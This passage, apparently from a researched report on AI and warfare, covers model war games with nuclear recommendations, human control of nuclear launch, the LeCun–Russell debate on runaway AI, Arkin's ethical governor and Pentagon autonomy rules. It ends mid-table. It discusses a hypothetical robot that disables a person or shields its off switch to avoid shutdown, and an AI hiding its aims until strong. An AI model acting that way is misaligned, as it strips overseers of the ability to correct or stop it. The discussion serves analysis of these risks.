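These results are disturbing, but the game encouraged some of this behaviour. It had winners and losers, and the scenarios included threats to a regime's survival. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario itself. The game also had no human players for comparison. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a war game about the United States and China that had no nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

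A larger study produced much lower rates of nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. It varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, which produced 380,560 responses. In the escalation scenarios, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of responses, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended actual use most often, 1.9 percent of the time, and was also the most likely to recommend no escalation at all.

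The two studies used different models and tasks. Payne's models fought an opponent over many turns, while those in the benchmark picked one answer from a list of five. The gap between the results is a reason not to quote either as the rate at which "AI" would use nuclear weapons. The benchmark also cannot show whether 8 or 23 percent is too high, because its questions have no correct answers and human experts did not answer them.

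Its most useful finding is that all five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 percent of the time, although the researchers shuffled the order of the options. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), models read a fixed history of nine rounds of rising conflict and then advised the only nuclear-armed side on its last move. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Recommendations that vary with such details support Anthropic's argument that current models are not reliable enough to run weapons by themselves.

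These experiments are more relevant to decision-support systems than to autonomous weapons. None of them tested a flash war between weapons, and no government has announced plans to let a language model launch missiles. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command, which runs America's nuclear forces, calling AI "integral" to its mission of analysing large streams of data. But Scharre and Michael Depp write in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon is giving the use of AI in nuclear operations lower priority than uses such as planning and intelligence analysis.

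### How automation could prevent a war

Computers might also make mistaken wars less likely. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that AI could improve how early-warning systems process, verify and present information. If a missile would arrive in 25 minutes and analysts needed 10 minutes to check the alarm, leaders would have 15 minutes to decide. Software that cut the checking to 4 minutes would give them 21.

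They would benefit only if they used the extra time to think. Daryl Kimball, the head of the Arms Control Association, warns that faster processing could instead speed up operations as a whole and leave less room for human oversight. Which effect the software has depends on the procedures for using it.

Supporters of autonomous weapons also argue that machines feel no fear or stress. Altmann and Sauer, who favour a ban, report the argument that a machine can hold its fire because it has no instinct to save itself. The drones in the border example could be ordered to accept the first loss and wait for a person to decide, which would break the chain of reactions. Accepting losses is easier when the drones are cheap. But an army that expected a massed attack might not be willing to risk the whole swarm.

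People also make the mistakes that critics attribute to machines. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computer had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but officers under stress believed it was descending towards them. Trusting the computer more might have saved lives, but the Patriot crew should have trusted theirs less, so a general rule to rely on either people or machines would have failed in one of the two cases.

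### What nuclear states have promised

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have promised in varying terms to keep humans in control of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. The United States and China jointly affirmed this commitment in November 2024.

These states have been much less willing to accept outside rules. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems and urged nuclear states to publish policies for ensuring it. The United Nations recorded 118 votes in favour of the draft and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance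 of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, report that every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* connects the American vote with the Trump administration's wider hostility to global governance of AI. On 4 December 2026, 75 countries that have renounced nuclear weapons repeated the call for human control at a conference that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted, according to The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

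A promise that a human will make the launch decision leaves out much of what leads up to it. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), the Nuclear Threat Initiative asks what human control means if leaders depend on AI to interpret a warning, or have so little time that they must. A president could keep the promise and still order a strike because AI had made a false alarm convincing. The organisation wants every nuclear state to hold regular independent reviews of how its systems might fail.

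Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed when they met in November 2026 that no "major military operation", nuclear or otherwise, should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If the agreement covers only major operations, it may not cover a clash between two drone patrols, which is how a flash war would probably start.

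Another arrangement between the two countries, a channel for dealing with AI incidents, may be more useful in such a clash. They agreed to set it up in September, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems as a further step. Neither could halt a battle that lasts seconds, but before the other side decided how to respond, a government could use them to explain that its drones had malfunctioned.

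## The view that runaway AI is not a real danger

Many AI researchers thought it a mistake to fear that machines would turn on their makers. The best-known sceptics of the late 2010s included Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who led AI research at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador. Andrew Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, and Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, were equally dismissive. Some of their reasons concerned what machines would want and how people would build them, and others concerned how soon capable machines would arrive. New AI abilities can undermine the arguments about timing much more than those about motives.

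### Intelligence without ambition

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, September 2019), Zador and LeCun argued that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They traced this confusion to our primate ancestors, among whom intelligence helped individuals gain rank and have offspring. In their view, intelligence is only a means of reaching goals. Animals got their goals from natural selection, which favoured those that survived and reproduced, but machines have no such history and can serve whatever goals people set.

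Even among intelligent animals, intelligence is only loosely linked to a drive to dominate. Orangutans live largely alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants cooperate in groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. Zador and LeCun concluded that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker made a related argument in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, blaming the fear on a confused view of intelligence as an all-powerful potion that grants wishes.

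Bostrom agrees that intelligence does not determine goals, but he and Stuart Russell expect trouble because staying switched on helps with almost any goal. When LeCun posted the article on Facebook, Russell replied with a toy problem, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. In it, a robot earns a reward only for fetching coffee, a person might switch it off first, and the robot can press a button that disables the person.

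Suppose the coffee is worth 1 point and the chance of being switched off is 1 percent. The robot averages 0.99 points if it leaves the person alone and 1 point if it presses the button, so it presses the button even without an instinct for survival or power.

Zador objected that people would retaliate. If pressing the button carried a 5 percent chance of destruction, the robot would average only 0.95 points and should leave the person alone. LeCun proposed changing the objective, for instance by deducting 100 points for harming anyone. Both answers work in the toy problem, but retaliation deters only a robot that people can defeat, and a penalty protects people only from the actions it covers, as the thought experiment about the drone and the communication tower showed. Zador added that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone. Russell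 replied that a machine nobody can switch off was one of the things he wanted to prevent.

*Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun* finds good points on both sides but also much confusion, partly because nobody asked how likely power-seeking was. Zador and LeCun gave a good reason not to expect machines to seek power for its own sake. The rest of their case depends on people choosing suitable goals and safeguards.

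### Brakes and turbojets

LeCun thought engineers could be trusted to keep AI under control. In a Facebook post quoted in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016), he compared a robot capable of taking over the world to a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off. He argued that building such a robot would take many stupid mistakes at once.

LeCun later preferred to compare AI with aircraft. He told TIME that nobody in 1960 would have built the first transatlantic jet and put a thousand people on board before testing it. Airliners became safe through decades of refinement, although anyone could have imagined hundreds of ways for a turbojet to fail. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes his prediction that mistakes with AI may hurt some people, as cars and planes have, but will not wipe out humanity. He also expects machines to be easier to govern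 than people, because engineers can rewrite a machine's objective directly, while societies have to rely on education and laws.

Aviation's impressive safety record depended on conditions that AI may not meet. In 1954 two British Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up over the Mediterranean. Investigators recovered wreckage from the seabed, tested another Comet in a water tank until its cabin burst, and traced the failures to metal fatigue. They could do this because each crash killed only the people on board and left evidence, and because the authorities could ground the other planes. A runaway AI might be impossible to shut down, and, as Bostrom warned, it might have behaved well in tests only because it was still weak.

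The engineering argument is therefore much stronger if small failures come before large ones, and Brooks (2017) expected them to. He wrote that long before any machine wanted to destroy humanity, there would be less intelligent belligerent machines, and before those, grumpy and annoying ones. People would adapt to each in turn. That is plausible for machines that misbehave openly, but less so for a machine with a reason to hide its aims.

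LeCun and Russell drew opposite lessons from Facebook's software. LeCun said the company had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. He took this as evidence that people can correct a bad objective. Russell thought it proved his point, since Facebook had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. The company fixed the mistake only after using the objective on the public, and the software did nothing to prevent the correction.

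Yoshua Bengio suggested in the same exchange that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. If failure meant extinction, a 0.1 percent chance of it would mean about eight million deaths on average. People could therefore disagree about whether the danger deserved attention even if they agreed on the odds.

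LeCun's confidence in engineering does not extend to today's chatbots. In a 2025 talk transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are "controllable and safe by design", unlike large language models, which developers try to make safe by fine-tuning. According to *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he agrees with many safety researchers that such models are uncontrollable but does not think they are powerful enough to be a threat. His reassurance about current models therefore depends on their limited abilities, and if he has underestimated those abilities, his belief that the models are uncontrollable becomes a reason for alarm.

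### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng thought that machines capable of turning on people were too remote to plan for. In February 2015 he told Splinter, for *The case against killer robots*, that he saw no realistic path to them from his and his colleagues' work. A year later, at a conference in San Francisco, he made his best-known comparison, that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). He told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that AI might take hundreds or thousands of years to become sentient, if it ever did.

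The comparison implies that the problem is distant and that nobody can do useful work on it yet. LeCun developed the second point in posts collected in Business Process Incubator's *Yann LeCun*. He wrote that researchers needed at least a hint of a design for a machine smarter than a house cat before urgently working out how to control machines smarter than people. He argued that nobody in 1925 could have made long-haul jets safe, because the turbojet had not been invented.

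This was a reasonable objection to spending heavily on the problem in 2016, but the danger being far off is not enough reason to wait. If capable machines are 30 years away and making them safe takes 20, researchers have ten years to spare. If the machines are 15 years away, researchers are already five years late. Nobody knew how long either would take. Ng's focus on sentience was also misplaced, since Russell's coffee robot does not need to be sentient to be dangerous.

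The timing argument has weakened greatly since then. By December 2026, AI models were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and doing a growing share of their research, and they had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. This progress makes "hundreds or thousands of years" hard to defend, though it does not show that a machine could overpower humanity soon. Researchers can also now test ideas about control on existing AI models.

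In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says that machines will at some point be as intelligent as humans in all domains. He thinks language models are the wrong route because they understand the physical world poorly and do not plan well. He is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, which is named after his term for the alternative. If his approach works, it will supply the design he said was missing.

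### The frisbee photograph

Brooks argued that people make exaggerated forecasts because they judge machines as they judge one another, inferring general competence from good performance on one task. If someone says that a photograph shows people playing frisbee in a park, we assume they also know roughly how far a person can throw a frisbee and whether a person can eat one. Image-labelling systems in 2017 could produce the same caption but could not answer such questions.

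Brooks thought ordinary words encouraged the mistake. People said AlphaGo "played" Go, but a small change to the rules that a good human player could handle would have defeated it. He also warned against assuming that rapid progress would continue. From 2003 to 2007, the storage in a $400 iPod doubled every year, from 10 to 160 gigabytes. Ten more years of doubling would have brought it to about 160,000, but the iPhone with the most storage in 2017 had 256, because customers already had room for all their music.

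The warning is still sensible, but its examples are out of date. Current models can answer the frisbee questions. Brooks also wrote in 2017 that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming course, which is no longer true. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) accepts that coding assistants have made progress but calls their field narrow. He correctly predicted in 2018 that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023, though he admits he did not know it would be language models.

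His main complaint about these models is that they produce text that sounds like an answer, whether or not it is true. ChatGPT once gave him detailed instructions for using functions in Apple's software that did not exist. He expects developers to make models useful by constraining them, though for most applications nobody has yet invented the mechanisms to do this. He doubts the models' competence, but he does not claim that they are safe without such constraints.

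Brooks's doubts about machines in the physical world have held up better. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, driverless Waymo taxis blocked intersections while waiting for remote staff to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights. Brooks wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* in July 2026 that he still expected no robot as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048.

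Brooks also argues that forecasters confuse the pace of research with the pace of adoption. He writes in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that software typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely. When a reader said AI was speeding this up, he replied that people always believe their own time is different. Slow adoption would give society longer to adjust to AI at work, but it offers less protection against a runaway program, which could copy itself without waiting for customers to buy it. Such a program might not need general competence if it was good enough at breaking into computers.

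### Whether one fear crowds out another

Several sceptics thought that talk of runaway AI was harmful as well as mistaken. Ng said people were using hype about evil AI to whitewash the more serious problem of lost jobs. Zador and LeCun complained that such talk distracted from economic disruption and the use of AI in weapons. The argument became much more prominent in 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial from that year, which called such narratives "fearmongering" and called for serious discussion of actual risks instead.

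Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news items about either AI's threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various dangers. The items about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same items changed ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group.

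| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| They are likely within ten years (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| They would matter if they happened (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After correction for the large number of tests, only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant. The fall of 0.42, the only result that looks like distraction, narrowly missed the usual threshold and did not recur in the larger third study. People in that study also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

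This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make readers stop caring about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. But people can rate every danger highly, while institutions such as parliaments and foundations have limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and notes that the experiments do not show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulation. The experiments also reveal little about weapons, since the immediate harms Hoes and Gilardi discuss are mostly civilian.

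Evidence is mixed on whether concern about extinction has diverted institutions from AI's present effects. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, issued after months of publicity about extinction, also covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs. Days later, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. But at the British government's AI summit that November, three of the four round tables on risk concerned dangers related to human extinction.

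In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) look for a mechanism that would make the distraction argument true. One candidate is that talk of extinction makes AI seem powerful and so attracts investment. Funding for generative AI increased almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they see no evidence that fear caused the increase. ChatGPT's success could explain both the funding and the fear. Uuk is not neutral, since he works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, but the point about cause and effect is sound.

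Warnings about extinction may be ineffective anyway. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that extinction warnings have not produced lasting public pressure, and that people become more concerned when they hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health.

### Sceptics who wanted limits on weapons

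Some people who doubt that machines will rebel still want to ban autonomous weapons. LeCun signed the 2015 open letter against them. Toby Walsh, who helped launch that letter, argued that the "singularity", the moment when machines begin to improve themselves beyond human understanding, might never be near. Noel Sharkey opposed robot soldiers largely because he thought machines were too stupid to tell civilians from fighters.

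Newspapers and commentators often failed to distinguish runaway AI from autonomous weapons. *AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) set Ng's remark about Mars against the company founders' letter on autonomous weapons, as if he had been answering it, but Ng had been talking about evil superintelligence. His comparison makes little sense for autonomous weapons, since one of them, the Israeli Harpy, had by then been in service for more than twenty years. Brooks complained the same year that the press confused the two subjects. He also thought many arguments about military robots were misguided, but did not say which.

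Zador and LeCun ended their article by imagining a third world war between armies of superintelligent robots. They wrote that the robots would remain under human command, so "we will have only ourselves to blame".

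## The view that autonomous weapons can be kept under command

If armed robots stay under human command, they might behave better than soldiers. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made this the best-known moral argument for autonomous weapons. He expected them to be imperfect but to break the laws of war less often than people do.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin begins his argument with how soldiers behave. In a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq, about one in ten admitted mistreating civilians, for instance by hitting them or needlessly destroying their property. Only 55 percent of the soldiers and 40 percent of the marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated someone.

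A machine feels no anger and does not want revenge for a dead friend. It also does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a soldier who waited might die. Arkin thought robots could combine information from more sensors than a person can, without sticking to a first impression as the officers of the *Vincennes* did. Robots deployed with soldiers might also record and report war crimes.

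A robot without anger can still attack the wrong people, so Arkin designed an "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. Other software proposes an attack, and the governor checks it before the weapon can fire. It applies two kinds of rules. Prohibitions come mainly from the laws of war, such as the ban on attacking civilians. Obligations come from the mission's orders and describe what the robot is there to attack. The robot may fire only if at least one obligation calls for the attack and no prohibition forbids it. The governor then estimates the harm to civilians from different weapons and firing positions. If even the best option would do too much harm for the target's military value, the robot does not fire.

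One of Arkin's simulations drew on a case from 2006, when an American drone found a large group of Taliban fighters at a funeral in Afghanistan and American forces did not attack because the fighters were in a cemetery. In the simulation, the governor also blocked the attack. But the simulation supplied facts that a real drone would have to work out. The drone would have to recognise the cemetery, tell fighters from mourners, notice anyone who was wounded or surrendering, and estimate how many civilians were nearby. If it mistook mourners for fighters, the governor could apply every rule correctly and still permit an attack on civilians.

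Arkin knew that machines could not yet do this reliably. He wanted to use them alongside soldiers in narrow missions, such as clearing buildings or countering snipers, and supported a moratorium until they could outperform people. He opposed a permanent ban because it would give up a chance to save civilians. Nobody has yet shown that a robot meets his standard in ground combat. The governor also restrains only armies that want it, since a dictator could remove it.

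### Speed, jamming and rivals

There is a military case for autonomous weapons even if they are no more humane than soldiers, because some attacks leave no time for a person to approve each shot. Suppose ten missiles fly towards a ship at 900 metres a second, and its radar first detects them 27 kilometres away. An operator has 30 seconds before they arrive, or three seconds per missile, even if the gun needs no time to fire. A large drone swarm creates the same problem at lower speeds.

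Jamming is another reason, as the war in Ukraine has shown. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones attacked airfields deep inside Russia. Their operators selected the targets, but Just Security reports that the drones could adjust their flight after losing the radio signal. Ukrainian intelligence describes a Russian drone, the V2U, that can reportedly find and attack targets without an operator.

Robots can also take risks in place of soldiers, for example by entering a building first. But Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, argued in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that taking people out of decisions to kill makes killing easier, and so makes it easier to go to war.

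The argument about rivals has the most influence in Washington. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised without announcement in April 2026, warns that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries Bloomberg's report on the document, says the doctrine also acknowledges that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. An army that refuses to automate may indeed lose to one that does, but its rivals can reason the same way, and if they all automate for that reason, they create the conditions for a flash war.

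### How Directive 3000.09 works

The Pentagon's main answer to these risks is Directive 3000.09, which it first issued in 2012. An official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon. The directive requires designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a deliberately vague standard. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, this judgment concerns how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A person can therefore exercise that judgment before launch without approving each shot.

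Suppose the army wants a drone that searches an area for enemy tanks and attacks any it finds. The drone counts as autonomous because it chooses which tanks to attack. Under the Department of Defense's 2023 directive, three senior officials must approve the project before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive the drone. The first group checks the design, the plans for realistic testing and a preliminary legal review. The drone must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intends, or else break off or ask an operator for further input. The second group checks the test results, whether trained operators can understand the drone and switch its functions off, and whether engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves. A substantial change to its algorithms, targets or surroundings requires a new review.

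Many weapons do not need this senior review, although they still need testing. A gun like the Phalanx is exempt when it defends a crewed ship against missiles under an operator's supervision. So are "semi-autonomous" weapons, which attack only what an operator has selected. The operator can select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class such as "tanks". The directive does not apply at all to cyber weapons or mines. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that it also leaves out the CIA, which has used armed drones.

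The 2023 version replaced the original, with these main changes:

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of testing | To "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated | To provide "sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant conditions |
| Supervised defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Those protecting crewed bases and vehicles, if they do not select people as targets | Also those protecting uncrewed vehicles, and only against objects |
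| Semi-autonomous drones that lose contact with their operators | Must not attack targets that no operator selected | No separate rule, but a drone meant to select its own targets in any mode counts as autonomous |
| Emergency waiver of the senior review | Cannot cover the legal review | No such exception, though the directive still requires legal reviews elsewhere |
| AI | No separate rules | Must follow the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI |

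The new version also added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the process. Breaking Defense concluded that it imposed no major new limits and turned a vague procedure into one that officials could follow. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, thought the revision was meant to help bring such weapons into the arsenal. Both readings can be right, because clear rules make it easier both to approve a weapon and to stop a bad one.

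Michael Horowitz, then the official responsible for the policy, confirmed in 2022 that no part of the Pentagon had triggered the full senior review in its first decade, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. The prospect of review may have discouraged risky projects, or the exemptions may have covered everything anyone wanted to build.

On 5 June 2026 Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive again within 90 days and review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for faster adoption of AI, but also for systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, a provision that followed the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over military uses of its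 models. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026) wrote to Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the update shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The 90-day deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

### States that think existing law is enough

Several military powers argue that they need no new treaty because humanitarian law already covers every weapon. That law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, to avoid civilian harm that would be excessive for the military advantage they expect, and to take precautions. Britain's Foreign Office opposed a ban in 2015 on the grounds that "international humanitarian law already provides sufficient regulation for this area". Russia has taken a similar view.

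The United States goes further and argues that autonomy can help armies obey the law. In a March 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, it wrote that automated functions could let weapons strike military targets "more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage". This is plausible in the case of a missile that recognises a tank and ignores the bus beside it. But the claim is about what the technology can do, and an army could use the same accuracy to strike more often.

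A state can oppose a treaty and still support human control. British military policy requires "appropriate human oversight", and a related document describes the aim as "meaningful human control" through human involvement suited to the context, according to The Cove. The dispute is mainly over whether states should accept a binding rule about the human role or judge for themselves what existing law requires of it. Existing law has the advantage of already being in force, but it gives less guidance when a commander activates a weapon without knowing which target it will attack, because someone still has to judge whether that attack is lawful.

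### The city street and the open sea

Ray Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, thinks machines cannot make that judgment in close combat. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Soldiers try to work out which from the child's behaviour and surroundings, while a computer compares patterns in an image. Ramos (2026) argues in *We Shot the Wrong People* that more data and computing power will not enable computers to do what soldiers do.

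The number of civilians matters as much as the accuracy of the machine. Suppose a drone scans 1,000 people in a town, 20 of whom are fighters. If its software recognises 95 percent of the fighters and mistakes 2 percent of the civilians for fighters, it will pick out 19 fighters and about 20 civilians. The same error rate would matter far less against missiles approaching a warship in the open sea, because there is little else in the air to hit.

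Defenders reply that people make these mistakes too, and Ramos's own story supports them. In August 2009, information from radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to point to the same enemy position. He authorised them to fire on it, but it was the wrong position, and two Rangers were wounded. He accepts that AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions in the information, but he wants it only to inform the decision.

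Defenders of this view can also propose keeping autonomous weapons away from crowded places, or allowing them to attack only objects such as tanks and radars. Ramos himself grants that they may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. This reply is convincing for a ship's gun but much less so for a drone that hunts people in a town. The directive partly reflects this difference. It exempts supervised weapons that defend against missiles from senior review, and it requires that review for weapons that select people as targets but does not forbid them.

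### Who answers for a mistake

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be held responsible if a truly autonomous weapon committed what would otherwise be a war crime. The programmers could not predict everything it would do, and may have warned the army of its limits. The commander did not choose the target, and punishing the machine would be meaningless. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

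The Pentagon replies that responsibility lies with "the human operator and the chain of command", as an official told NOTUS. This answer works well when a commander is careless. An officer who launches a drone knowing that it confuses ambulances with army trucks has made a reckless decision, and the drone's autonomy does not excuse it.

It works less well when everyone has acted reasonably. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and the swarm searches for them one by one. If it then makes an unlawful attack, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target should answer for it. International law can hold commanders responsible for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about, but a drone cannot commit a crime,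 so the rule does not clearly cover its attacks.

Deaths for which nobody is criminally guilty also result from honest human mistakes, and a state can still investigate and compensate the victims. With autonomous weapons, however, the decision may be spread among engineers, testers, officials and commanders, none of whom made the final choice. Arkin's design is meant to reduce this problem by having the operator accept responsibility before a mission and by recording anyone who overrides the governor. This identifies a person to question but does not give that person the knowledge or time to prevent the mistake. Human Rights Watch considers the 2023 directive an inadequate response to concerns about accountability.

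### When approval becomes a habit

Keeping a person in charge helps little if automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, leads that person to approve whatever the machine suggests. An operator who has seen a thousand correct recommendations has good reason to expect the next one to be correct. Defenders answer that the remedy is better training, clearer displays and thorough testing, all of which the directive requires. They can add that the objection weakens the case for requiring human approval, because a weapon whose approval is only a formality is already close to autonomous, and an army would do better to test it as if it were.

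Horowitz told NOTUS he was not very worried about the coming update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. Commanders have strong reasons to avoid weapons that might hit their own troops. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US special operations forces, said in AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) that he could imagine AI determining targets, but only if people could be confident it would use violence where they intended.

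An October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, gives reason to doubt that testing and monitoring are always adequate. The GAO surveyed ten officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their projects' requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and the principles come from a memo rather than the directive's binding rules. But the GAO also found that 29 of 64 planned actions on responsible AI remained incomplete in April, as UA.News' *GAO* reports.

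The pressure to move quickly is growing. In September 2026 Hegseth told officials to complete legal reviews of anti-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapons, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Delay can kill soldiers under drone attack. The army also wants to speed up the fielding of autonomous firepower and combat vehicles by fiscal year 2028, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The office that helps teach Pentagon staff to use AI responsibly had filled three of its ten positions by February, and the GAO does not expect it to fill the rest.

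## Whether people fear the machine, its user or the act of killing

Some people oppose autonomous weapons because they expect the machines to escape human control, and others because they expect the machines to obey people they distrust. Many think it is wrong for a machine to kill a person, however reliable it is and whoever commands it. Only the first of these reasons involves the fear of runaway AI, but a poll that just counts supporters and opponents doesn't show which reasons people have.

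### The polls for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned the three largest polls on the subject, which the market research company Ipsos conducted online. In January 2017, 56 percent of respondents in 23 countries opposed autonomous weapons. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019) reported that 61 percent of 18,795 adults polled in late 2018 were opposed, 22 percent were in favour and 17 percent were unsure. Two years later, opposition was again 61 percent, across 28 countries, according to Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021).

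Ipsos told people that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of weapons that, unlike current drones, could select and attack targets without human intervention. It then asked how they felt about using such weapons in war. The description is accurate and avoids the phrase "killer robots". But it opens with a UN review and mentions no military benefit, which may encourage doubts, and the survey's sponsor was campaigning for a ban.

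Human Rights Watch, which coordinated the campaign, took the rise between 2017 and 2018 as a sign that public sentiment was hardening. The three countries Ipsos added in 2018 do not explain the rise, since the average without them is still 61 percent. Much of the rise came from a few countries, especially China (up 24 points) and Turkey (up 21), where the online samples represent better-off and better-connected people. In Russia, opposition fell by 10 points. Human Rights Watch says the wording changed slightly between the two polls, while Ipsos says it stayed the same.

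India and Israel were the countries most favourable to autonomous weapons in 2018. Half of Indian respondents supported the weapons and 37 percent opposed them, while Israelis split evenly at 41 percent each. Opposition was highest in Turkey, at 78 percent. Smaller majorities opposed the weapons in Russia (59 percent), Britain (54 percent) and the United States (52 percent), whose governments were resisting a ban.

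Ipsos also gave opponents a list of possible concerns, from which they could choose several.

| Concern | All opponents, 2018 | American opponents, 2018 | All opponents, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|
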